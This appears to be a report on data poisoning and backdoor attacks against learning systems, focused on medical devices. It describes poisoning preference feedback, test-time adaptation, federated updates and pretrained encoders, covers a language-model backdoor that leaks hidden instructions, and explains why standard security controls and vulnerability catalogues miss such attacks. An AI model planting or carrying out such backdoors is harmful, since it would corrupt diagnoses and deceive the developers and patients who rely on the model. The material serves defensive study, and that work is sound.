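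They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned. On multiple-choice questions, the share of false answers about invented things like the wag rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker added the real question to the coin-flip prompt. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. In another experiment, they planted false financial headlines. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model picked the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. As in the work by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

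The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the usual amount of poisoning, the model went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. With 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant and appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact. They simulated the votes, but a commercial developer may filter real ones.

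Their results still matter for medical software, because a diagnostic tool that retrained on doctors' "accept" and "reject" clicks would learn from the same kind of signal. The people clicking wouldn't have to be malicious. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules. A developer who trained on that praise would have rewarded the chatbot for breaking those rules.

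The famous early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes it as an experiment in "conversational understanding" with the persona of a teenage girl. Tay was offline within two days, and Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). According to The Next Web (2016), Microsoft had built in filters and tested the bot with a small group of users, and it blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a "specific vulnerability", which it did not describe.

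Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows that the public can ruin a product just by using it, even after its developer has tested it. It is weaker evidence of poisoning, because Microsoft never said whether users had changed the model's parameters. A bot that only repeated what people typed, or imitated the tone of a conversation, could have produced similar tweets without learning anything lasting.

### Adapting to unlabelled inputs

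Some models adjust themselves without votes or labels. In test-time adaptation, a model changes its parameters in response to the inputs it is processing, usually because they differ from its training data. For example, an image classifier might adjust to a new hospital's scanner. Without correct answers to learn from, it might change its parameters to make its predictions more confident, or train on those predictions as if they were correct.

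These systems often process inputs in batches and use the average and spread of each batch to rescale everything in it. One user's images can therefore affect how the model processes another's. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reviews earlier attacks in which a few malicious inputs in a batch sharply reduced a model's accuracy. These attacks can be easy to notice, for example because the model suddenly starts giving one answer far too often.

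Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, developed a less noticeable attack. The attacker submits slightly altered images to a shared service. When the service adapts to them, it begins to misclassify images in the same batch that carry a chosen trigger, such as a small patch. This creates a backdoor in a model that was clean when released, and the attacker never touches the training data or sees other users' images. Across three sets of ordinary photographs and five adaptation methods, the attack worked between 67% and 97% of the time. They compared the model's overall mix of answers on one of these sets, and it stayed close to normal.

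Common defences worked poorly. Discarding inputs that the model finds uncertain failed, because the attack images made it more confident than normal ones did. The attack still worked about 80% of the time when the median of a batch was used instead of the average. Averaging the model's parameters over many updates, so that no single batch has much influence, cut the attack's success rate to about 13%, but the attacker could raise it to roughly 41% by blurring, cropping or flipping the malicious images.

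The attack works only if the attacker has a copy of the original model and the malicious images land in the same batch as the victim's. A device that processes one patient's scans by itself would therefore be a poor target, while a cloud service shared by many hospitals would be a better one. The timing is still a problem for regulators, because the service updates the model and returns its answers in a single step, so nobody can test the updated version before it is used.

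### When honest data washes the poison out

A product that keeps learning can also unlearn the effects of an attack. Suppose the attack on the heart monitor stops when the baseline is 3.33 beats too high. Each honest reading of 70 then removes 1% of the remaining error, so the error halves after 69 readings and falls to a tenth after about 230. Forgetting old readings speeds up this recovery, but it also makes the attack easier. If the monitor had started with 100 readings and never discarded any, an attacker with full control of the sensor would have needed about 95 false readings to cause the same error, instead of 67. It would then have taken 195 honest readings to halve the error and 1,755 to cut it to a tenth.

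If the baseline has already reached 80 when the attack stops, the monitor rejects genuine readings of 70, so the baseline stays wrong until someone resets it.

New data removes the effect of poisoning when the learner accepts that data, the data contradicts what the model learned from the poison, and the attacker has stopped or supplies too small a share of the data to maintain the effect. All three conditions can hold when the attack has shifted the model's baseline. Clean records usually don't contradict a backdoor, however, because they don't contain its trigger.

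Experiments on language models give mixed results. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models switch to German, then trained them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded at different rates depending on how they had spread the poisoned documents through the earlier training. With only three cases to compare, they did not try to state a general rule.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that backdoors fade much less in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on one benchmark and every time on another. Poisoned data had made up a very large share of the original training data, 50% and 25%, so a lightly poisoned model might recover better. Clean data can even make things worse, as in the number-list experiment by Clarke and colleagues.

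An attacker can also plan for the clean data a model will learn from later. *BadGCL* (2026) considers continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks one after another, here on data about networks of connected items. The attacker can poison only the first task and has to find a trigger that will survive all the later, clean updates. By then, the poisoned data may no longer be available to inspect. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) studies a setting in which the learner has access only to the current task's data. A manufacturer in that position could restore a saved copy of the model, but it would need to know when the poisoning began, which is hard to tell if the attack is slow.

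## Attacks through shared model updates and pretrained components

A manufacturer doesn't always have the data used to train its model. Hospitals may be unable to share patient records, so they train the model at their own sites and send the manufacturer the updated parameters. A manufacturer may also start from a model that another company has already trained. Either way, the manufacturer uses parameters that someone else computed from data it can't see, and an attacker can tamper with those parameters directly.

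### How hospitals train one model together

Google researchers introduced federated learning for mobile phones, as McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) describe in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Suppose ten hospitals use it to train a model that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays. Training goes in rounds:

1. A coordinator, which might be the manufacturer, sends the current model to every hospital.
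2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own X-rays.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters. The X-rays stay where they are.
4. The coordinator averages the parameters, and the result is the model for the next round.

The average gives more weight to hospitals with more data:

new w = the sum of (n_k / n) × w_k over all hospitals k

Here w_k stands for the parameters from hospital k, n_k is the number of X-rays it trained on, and n is the total across all the hospitals. Hospitals can instead send their updates, the changes from the old parameters, which the coordinator then averages.

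Real medical networks typically have three to six hospitals, according to *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026). The rounds of model updates can also continue after the product is in use, so a dishonest member may get many chances to interfere.

### One dishonest hospital in ten

Suppose all ten hospitals have the same amount of data and each sends a change to a single parameter. Nine honest hospitals send 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and so on up to 0.14, which add up to 0.90. If the tenth sends 0.10, the parameter rises by 0.10.

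A dishonest tenth hospital wants the parameter to fall by 0.50 instead. It sends −5.90, and the average becomes (0.90 − 5.90) / 10 = −0.50. For any change U that it wants, it sends 10U − 0.90. The same sum works for every parameter, so one hospital can choose the whole model. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this is possible with any weighted average in which every participant counts for something. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants that may behave in any way at all, through malice or malfunction.)

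An attacker can plant a backdoor in a shared model without knowing what updates the other nine participants in the round will send. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, observed that honest changes roughly cancel out late in training, so the attacker only has to scale up the change it wants. They simulated 100 participants training a classifier of everyday photographs. One dishonest participant, acting in one round, planted a backdoor that worked almost every time at first and then gradually weakened, while accuracy on the main task held up. When the same participant's data was poisoned but its update was not scaled up, a single round was not enough to plant the backdoor.

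### Why privacy protection hides the attacker

If the coordinator can see the updates, it can easily spot one of −5.90 among values near 0.10. But a hospital has good reason to keep its updates private, because they can leak the data behind them. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model whose update can reveal exactly which words a person typed.

*Secure aggregation* lets the coordinator learn only the total of the participants' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) proposed a version for federated learning, and NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* mentions that Google has deployed such systems. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes an approach in which each pair of participants shares a secret random number, which one adds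 to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose hospital A's update is 12, hospital B's is 15, their shared secret number is 90, and all sums wrap around at 100. A sends 12 + 90 = 102, which wraps to 2. B sends 15 − 90 = −75, which wraps to 25. The coordinator can't learn anything about a hospital's update from that hospital's number alone, but it can add the two numbers to get 2 + 25 = 27, the correct total.

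If B's update is malicious, the coordinator still receives a random-looking number from B, just as it does from A. The coordinator can test the combined model, which would probably reveal general damage but usually not a backdoor. Even a failed test wouldn't identify the hospital responsible.

Some newer methods try to keep updates private while still allowing inspection. *FORTA* (2025) describes systems that calculate the distances between hidden updates, so that the coordinator can drop outliers without reading them. These systems have to encode the parameters as whole numbers within a limited range, and widening the range reduces the risk of errors but adds overhead. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) describes other hybrids, which add checks for particular kinds of attacker. But *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption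 for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says it is still unclear whether attack-resistant ways of combining updates are compatible with existing secure aggregation.

Even inspecting the updates might not reveal which participants are malicious. NIST's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* warns that there is often no observable difference between a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data.

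### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

If the coordinator can see individual updates, it can replace the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Researchers call this robust aggregation.

The median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. With ten hospitals, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth values. When the dishonest hospital sends −5.90, the median change is 0.095, close to the honest average of 0.10. The median works as long as fewer than half the participants are dishonest, which means up to four of the ten hospitals.

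To compute the trimmed mean, the coordinator drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both this rule and the median. Dropping one value from each end removes −5.90 and 0.14, and the average of the other eight is again 0.095. The coordinator has to drop at least as many values from each end as there are dishonest hospitals. With ten hospitals, it can drop at most four from each end, which leaves two to average.

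Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which selects one hospital's complete update and discards the other nine. To protect against f dishonest participants out of n, the coordinator scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it, then selects the update with the lowest score. The method requires 2f + 2 < n, so it tolerates up to three dishonest hospitals out of ten and none out of four.

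A result within these limits can still move the model the wrong way. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two dishonest ones send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is a value an honest participant sent but has the opposite sign from the honest average.

These rules can also discard updates from honest hospitals. Suppose the hospital that sent 0.14 sends 0.60 instead because it treats mostly children, whose X-rays look different. The median and the trimmed mean both stay at 0.095, so the model learns nothing extra from those children. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum assumes that honest participants all draw their data from the same population, which is seldom true of hospitals.

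### Tests on real hospital data

Malkani tested eight ways of combining updates on three medical datasets: heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions and skin lesions at six centres. Malkani kept each hospital's or region's records together, as they are in real life. Each hospital took a turn as the attacker.

With one attacker, plain unweighted averaging lost 8.8 points of performance on breast cancer and 9.4 on skin lesions. Robust rules reduced these losses to 1.5 to 2.9 points and 2.2 to 5.5 points, respectively. They hardly helped with heart disease, where accuracy under attack was 64.3% with plain averaging and 64.1% to 65.0% with the unweighted robust rules. Krum couldn't be used there because it needs at least five participants to tolerate one attacker.

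The largest of the six skin centres held 53.4% of the training images. When Malkani weighted the median by the amount of data, that centre alone determined the result, and when it attacked, accuracy fell to roughly the level of random guessing. With an unweighted median, accuracy fell by about 11 points when the same centre attacked. Losing the centre's honest data accounted for 7.5 of those points, and the attack itself for less than 4. A manufacturer that looked only at the total drop might wrongly conclude that the defence had failed.

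Malkani also measured which hospitals the rules discounted when nobody was attacking. The Swiss heart hospital, with only 30 training patients, had about half an equal share of influence under the unweighted median and none under the weighted one. On skin lesions, the unweighted median discounted the largest centre. Influence depended on how unusual a hospital's updates were, which its size did not reliably predict. On breast cancer, by contrast, Krum picked the update from Canada, with 40 patients, far more often than an equal share would allow, and performance fell from 82 to 69 on a 100-point scale without any attack.

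A defence can make an attack more damaging. In one heart disease test, the attacker kept its update within the normal spread of honest ones. Plain averaging left accuracy at the worst-served hospital about the same, but taking the median of the updates cut it by 9.5 points. Centred clipping, which limits how far any one update can pull the model, lost almost no accuracy when all the updates were honest and gave the best overall results.

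Malkani used simple models and attacks that aimed to damage general performance, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors. Krum may be a poor choice against backdoors because it adopts one update whole, so if it selects the attacker's, no honest updates dilute it. In a simulation using photographs, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack more effective. In the medical image tests in *Secure yet fragile*, two variations on plain averaging, FedProx and FedBN, gave only partial protection against backdoors, and only on some datasets.

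Other researchers think the danger is overstated. Chen, Zhao and colleagues reran well-known attacks under more realistic conditions in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) and found them less stable and often less effective. Many earlier experiments had assumed that several attackers take part in every round. If a server picks 10 of 100 phones at random for each round, an attacker has to control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four picked in nearly every round.

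That is reassuring for phones, but much less so for hospitals. If four hospitals take part in every round, one compromised hospital is always a quarter of the participants. Chen and colleagues also found that most federated learning platforms still use simple averaging, and only three of the 14 they list offer a robust rule such as Krum. Testing is another weak point, because developers tend to build each system differently. Mat Weldon of the UK's Office for National Statistics says in NIST's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* that it is easier to design a new federated system than to test it by attacking it.

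### Backdoors in downloaded models

A pretrained component is supplied as a file of parameters. In an imaging product, the component is often an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing it. The manufacturer adds a final layer that turns those numbers into a diagnosis, then fine-tunes the model on its own scans.

A backdoor can survive any amount of training on clean data. For example, if a supplier delivered the blood-test classifier from earlier with w = −10, training on clean records would not change w.

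In a real network, the backdoor shares parameters with ordinary features, so clean training does disturb it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) approximates the effect of one small training step, which can be written as:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (g_clean · g_backdoor)

The backdoor loss is low when the backdoor works well, and η is the size of the step. Each g is the gradient of a loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens the backdoor. How long a backdoor lasts therefore depends on its initial strength and on what the manufacturer trains the model to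 do next.

Retraining every layer of a model can remove a backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier attack whose success rate fell from 99% to zero after such retraining, but they built one that survives it. The attacker plants a backdoor in an encoder and suppresses it before release, so that it stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model on clean data. In a test on satellite images, the trigger worked 0.01% of the time in the released encoder and 87% of the time after fine-tuning. A manufacturer that tested the encoder before fine-tuning it would have found almost no sign of the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

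They also tested the attack on images of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients. The victim fine-tuned the model on clean images from three hospitals, and the researchers tested it on images from a fourth. With one common type of encoder, accuracy on images without the trigger was 88%, and the trigger changed the answer from "tumour" to "no tumour" on 72% of the tumour images. With a newer encoder, DINOv2, accuracy without the trigger was 99%, and the trigger worked on 40% of the tumour images.

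The attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will use the encoder for. When Jin and colleagues prepared an attack for photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits instead, the attack almost never worked. But a supplier of medical encoders could make a good guess at what its customers will use them for.

Two standard scanning tools missed the dormant backdoor in all five encoders tested. After fine-tuning, one of the tools flagged one model out of five, but identified the wrong classes. Removing little-used parts of a fine-tuned model cut the attack's success to 20% but also cut normal accuracy from about 92% to 62%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy but also raised the attack's success to 48%. CLIP-Inspector, a tool that works only on CLIP models, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models, and repairing them cut the attack's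 success to about 2%.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted a backdoor that made a language model reveal its developer's hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model built on a clean base.

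In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning a small language model on new tasks cut a backdoor's success rate to 67% but also made the model worse at its original task. Developers often mix in some of the old clean data to prevent such forgetting. When the researchers did this, performance on the original task recovered and the backdoor's success rate returned to 100%. A device maker that retrains on a mixture of old and new records could preserve an inherited backdoor in the same way.

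A manufacturer may be unable to inspect the original training data. It often has only the parameters, from which it can't recover the training records, and the supplier may be unwilling or unable to share the data. Even full access might not help. In the attack by Jin and colleagues, the encoder can pass for one trained on ImageNet, a well-known public collection of photographs. The attacker adds the backdoor afterwards, using a separate set of images, so a manufacturer could examine every picture in ImageNet and find nothing wrong.

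## Why standard security controls miss a poisoned model

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that detects tumours on chest X-rays, and retrains it every year on images from the hospitals that use it. At one hospital, a radiology technician puts a small mark in the corner of 250 X-rays that show tumours, records each patient as healthy, and uploads the images over several months. If this is enough to plant a backdoor, the next version of the software will score as well as the last one on the manufacturer's test set, but it will usually miss the tumour when an X-ray carries the mark.

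The manufacturer's security team is competent and follows normal practice. Most of its controls check people, files and program code. Here the technician has permission to upload, the files arrive intact and the code has no faults.

### Access control, encryption and hashes

Access control checks whether a person is allowed to do something. The technician has a login, and uploading X-rays is part of the job, so the system accepts the images and the uploads look routine in its log. The common rule of splitting sensitive tasks between people could help. If only a radiologist could record the diagnosis, the technician would need an accomplice or a harder attack that doesn't change the labels.

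Encryption scrambles the X-rays before they travel to the manufacturer, so that only someone with the key can read them. Modern forms also reveal whether anyone tampered with them on the way. But these images were already false when the hospital encrypted them, so the manufacturer receives exactly what the technician sent.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single pixel of an image gives a completely different result. If the manufacturer hashes an X-ray when it arrives and gets the same value on the day of training, it can be practically certain that nobody changed the file in between. But a matching hash doesn't show whether the patient was healthy. The technician added the mark and the false label before anyone computed the first hash, so every later check succeeds.

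A digital signature also shows who vouched for a file. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends signing original datasets and having each person who changes the data sign the change. These signatures wouldn't stop the technician, but they would help investigators find every record the technician had changed, once they had a reason to look.

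A hash can reveal that data changed after the hash was recorded, but not that the data was already poisoned. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures there, and NSA says an effective attack on one such dataset can cost as little as $60. A hash catches this if the people who compiled the list recorded one for each original picture. Another attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its content twice a month. An attacker edits pages just before a snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the false text before volunteers can remove it. The agencies cite an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The snapshot's hash would still match, because the false text was there when the snapshot was made.

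Data from a product in use is more like the Wikipedia snapshot. A new X-ray or robot recording has no earlier trusted copy, so its first hash can only record what arrived. Hashing a model that learns continuously doesn't help much either. Every legitimate update changes its parameters, so the security team should expect its hash to differ from the released file's.

### Inventories, scanners and break-in tests

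The clean and poisoned versions of the X-ray software use the same libraries, so they could have identical software bills of materials. Some companies also list datasets and pretrained models. An entry such as "X-rays from Hospital 7, 2026" would be accurate but wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the images. If the hospital later discovered the fraud, the manufacturer could use the entry to identify which of its products had used that data.

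Vulnerability scanners compare a product's components with public lists of known flaws. *Risks in AI models*, the documentation for a commercial scanner, explains that these lists cover machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch but don't directly address flaws in models. Some scanners also look for malicious program code hidden in a model file. The backdoor in the X-ray software is a pattern in the model's ordinary parameters, not program code.

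In fuzz testing, a program called a fuzzer feeds random or malformed inputs to the software and checks for crashes. Suppose the technician's mark is a 4-by-4 block of black and white pixels. A fuzzer that filled the right corner of tumour X-rays with random black and white pixels would produce the mark about once in 2^16 = 65,536 tries. The software would then usually output "healthy", which is a normal result, so the fuzzer would record no fault. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, the fuzzer would practically never produce the mark. Comparing the software's outputs for the same X-ray with different corners might expose the backdoor, but few testers would think of doing this unless they already suspected the corner.

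Penetration testers might find a weak password or an unpatched server, and fixing it would close a route that a poisoner could use. But they normally stop once they have shown that they can get in. To show that false records can corrupt the model, they would have to plant some, wait for the manufacturer to retrain the model, and test it with the right trigger.

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft on applying general security practice to AI, recommend learning from "AI red teaming", in which testers attack the AI system itself, and from joint tests with suppliers of models and data. A red team could add its own marked X-rays to a copy of the training set to test how well the manufacturer's checks catch them, but this wouldn't find a backdoor that somebody else had planted.

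### Giving the flaw a number and a score

Suppose the technician confesses. If the poisoning were an ordinary software flaw, it could get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a catalogue where users of an affected product can look up publicly known flaws.

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that individual models usually shouldn't get CVE numbers. CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and NVIDIA thinks poisoned training data doesn't fit that definition. It would instead assign the number to the software that loads the model. This makes sense when that software opens model files unsafely, but less sense for the X-ray software, where the program that loads the model has no defect and updating it would fix nothing. A model that someone has secretly taught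 to miss tumours has also arguably lost its integrity. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it has an interest in how this question is settled.

A CVE request would be awkward to complete even if the policy allowed it. In a pilot for organisations that it calls "Frontier AI Researchers", the CVE Program requires reproducible evidence, a weakness type, an identifiable product and the best available information on affected versions. Testers could reproduce the fault because the confession reveals the trigger, but without the confession they might have only a suspicion. Their evidence would also be a measure of how often the fault occurs, such as in 80% of marked X-rays, and someone would have to decide what rate counts as proof.

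Version numbers identify a model's annual releases, but a heart monitor that adapts to each patient soon has different parameters in every unit, so a poisoned monitor and a clean one can both be labeled "version 2.1."

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE and two related databases suit static flaws in code but lack support for flaws that come from data, and it calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, considers it unclear whether the CVE system is ready for AI, and sorts CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into ordinary flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on AI itself. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants at a July meeting found gaps in how the program identifies products and assigns numbers, but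 reached no clear consensus on broader changes.

The lack of a number matters most for pretrained components. If fifty manufacturers build on the same poisoned model and one of them discovers the backdoor, the scanners at the other forty-nine have no number to match.

Security teams often use a severity score from 0 to 10 to decide what to fix first. In version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the base score depends mainly on how an attacker reaches the target, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether another person has to help, and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Suppose an analyst decides that the X-ray attack works over a network, is easy, needs an ordinary login and no help, and severely harms integrity alone. The standard weights give:

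impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

The total is 6.43, which the rules round up to 6.5, a "medium" score. An analyst who thought the attack was difficult and needed high privileges would get 4.4, also "medium". An organisation can adjust the score to its own circumstances, but the base formula has no term for the number of patients, the share of marked X-rays the model gets wrong, or the time it takes to retrain.

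### Repairing the model

A programmer fixes an ordinary flaw by finding the faulty line, changing it and checking that the input that caused the problem no longer does, but the X-ray software has no faulty line to change. Megas and colleagues describe remedies for AI incidents that range from restoring data from a backup, to going back to an older version, to retraining the model completely.

Reverting to an earlier version works if the manufacturer still has one from before the technician's first upload. The manufacturer could do this quickly, but would lose a year of improvements. If the backdoor came with a pretrained component, every earlier version may contain it. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that a fault may also exist in previous models, and that building a new model without it may then be difficult. A continuously learning product may have no earlier version unless someone saved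 one.

They therefore recommend protected, regularly tested backups of validated models and clean training datasets. But it is hard to know which datasets are clean, since last spring's backup might contain the first fifty marked X-rays. For AI used in cyber defence, they advise testing backups for poisoning before restoring them, which again requires a way to detect the poison.

Retraining on the same data would probably recreate the backdoor, so investigators have to find the poisoned records. Signed uploads would let them remove everything the technician sent, but otherwise they might find only some of the poisoned images. If the X-ray model behaved like the language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned, removing 150 of the 250 marked images would leave 100, which was too few to plant a backdoor in those experiments. Removing only 50 would leave 200, and the new model could easily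 learn the backdoor again.

NSA also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. It limits this advice to cases with few poisoned examples and says that adding clean data can't repair a model that has already finished training. The advice is reasonable for an attack that shifts a cutoff but weak for a backdoor, which clean data can even strengthen.

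If the manufacturer knows the trigger, it could send out a conventional software update that blanks out the corner of each X-ray before the model processes it, and it could test a retrained model on marked images. Otherwise, a good score won't show that the retrained model is clean, because the poisoned model scored well too.

A retrained model may also behave differently in ways unrelated to the attack. Megas and colleagues say it can be impossible to predict the effect of a change to a model without making it and testing the result. The manufacturer of a medical device may then need a regulator's approval before releasing the retrained model.

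### What ordinary security does prevent

The technician example arguably makes standard controls look worse than they are. Many poisoners would first have to steal a login, break into a data store or tamper with a supplier's model, and ordinary controls reduce all of these risks. If an attacker replaces the model on the update server, a signature check should catch it. If an attacker steals a password, a second login factor may stop them from uploading anything.

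Megas and colleagues consider the integrity of stored data extremely important for AI, but say that the protections, such as encryption and backups, "remain the same" as for other software. They say the same about checking that software is authentic, although they think this matters more for AI because companies can see so little of what is inside other firms' tools.

NSA also treats poisoning as a supply-chain problem. It advises companies to choose suppliers carefully and to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. The certificate would cover only known compromised data, so a supplier fooled by a poisoner could sign it in good faith.

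Standard security controls do reduce much of the risk, as the objection holds. An attacker who can't break in has to recruit an insider or find some other legitimate way to supply data, and both are harder than using a stolen password. But the controls do much less about people who are supposed to contribute data, such as the technician or a hospital in a federated learning project. They also do little about public sources, because an attacker can publish fake medical articles on a website without breaking into anything.

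The physical environment poses a similar problem. If someone warms a temperature sensor by hand or puts a misleading object in front of a robot, the device accurately records what is there and securely sends the data to the manufacturer. Access rules can't cover everyone who might walk past a robot in a shop.

How well standard security controls protect against poisoning depends on where a product gets its data. They might cover most of the risk if a manufacturer trains a locked model once, on data from a few hospitals it has vetted. But a product that learns from use gets nearly all its new training data from authorised users and its surroundings, where these controls are weakest.

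### General security frameworks

Companies usually organise their security controls using a published framework. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 is voluntary and groups security work under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, so it is relevant to factory robots. IEC 81001-5-1 covers security work throughout the life of health software.

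None of these binds a manufacturer unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it. Their rules on access, suppliers and changes can protect training data if the company includes that data among the things it protects. They cover changes to software and systems in general but have no special procedure for a model that changes itself. A manufacturer could probably pass an ISO/IEC 27001 audit and still ship the poisoned X-ray software, because an auditor checks how the company manages security, not whether a patient's label is true.

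### Frameworks written for AI

AI-specific frameworks mention poisoning, but most are voluntary and some are unfinished. NIST finalized its catalogue of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, in March 2025. It is voluntary guidance that a security team could use to decide which attacks to consider.

The draft by Megas and colleagues goes through the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework and adds advice for AI. It lists data poisoning and feedback loops that amplify errors among the new risks. Its most relevant advice on learning after release is to keep a versioned record of every change to a model or its training data. But the draft says only that standard practices apply to securing AI systems against flaws that outsiders report, which would not help much with the X-ray software.

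NIST has not finalized the draft. It closed the comment period in January 2026, held three working sessions in April and May, and is reviewing comments, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page. The new name follows a September 2026 executive order that requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to AI. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue, but private manufacturers generally don't have to. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page describes five planned sets of controls, including one for using and fine-tuning predictive models, which would suit the X-ray software. NIST (2026) has published an annotated outline of that set for discussion, but no public draft yet.

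Europe has a finished standard, EN 304 223, which the standards body ETSI published in December 2025. According to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223* summary, it lists data poisoning among the risks that traditional software does not have. The standard grew out of an April 2025 specification, which ETSI (2025) describes as 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions covering five phases of a system's life.

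According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the standard covers deployed systems that rely on deep neural networks. The heart monitor with a moving baseline would therefore fall outside it, although an attacker can poison that monitor too. The standard is also voluntary. Estonia's catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists no related EU directive or regulation, so following the standard doesn't appear to give a manufacturer the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

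MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, run by MITRE, the US non-profit that also maintains the CVE list. Megas and colleagues recommend it as a source of information about threats, but it contains no requirements that a manufacturer could pass or fail. A security team could use it to plan a poisoning exercise before each retraining.

The most direct advice about learning after release comes from NSA and its partners, although their guidance isn't binding either. They say developers need to verify and validate a model each time new data or user feedback enters it, and should protect that data as carefully as the original training set. They also recommend cleaning the data before using it to adjust the model's parameters. A manufacturer that retrains once a year could do all this, but a service that uses test-time adaptation could not.

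The agencies' advice on telling an attack from drift is less convincing. They say that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. That may be true on average, but a patient attacker can exploit it. The attack on the heart monitor moved its baseline in tiny steps, and the technician spread the marked X-rays over several months. A team that followed this advice could mistake either attack for drift. One remedy the agencies recommend for drift is regular retraining on the latest data, which would feed more of the attacker's records into the model.

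## Security review of AI medical devices before sale

Suppose the technician's 250 marked images are already in the training set for the first version of the X-ray software, which hasn't been sold yet. To sell it in the United States, the manufacturer has to send FDA a marketing submission. One part of the submission reports how well the software finds tumours, which a backdoored model can still do well, and another part covers security.

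### What Section 524B requires

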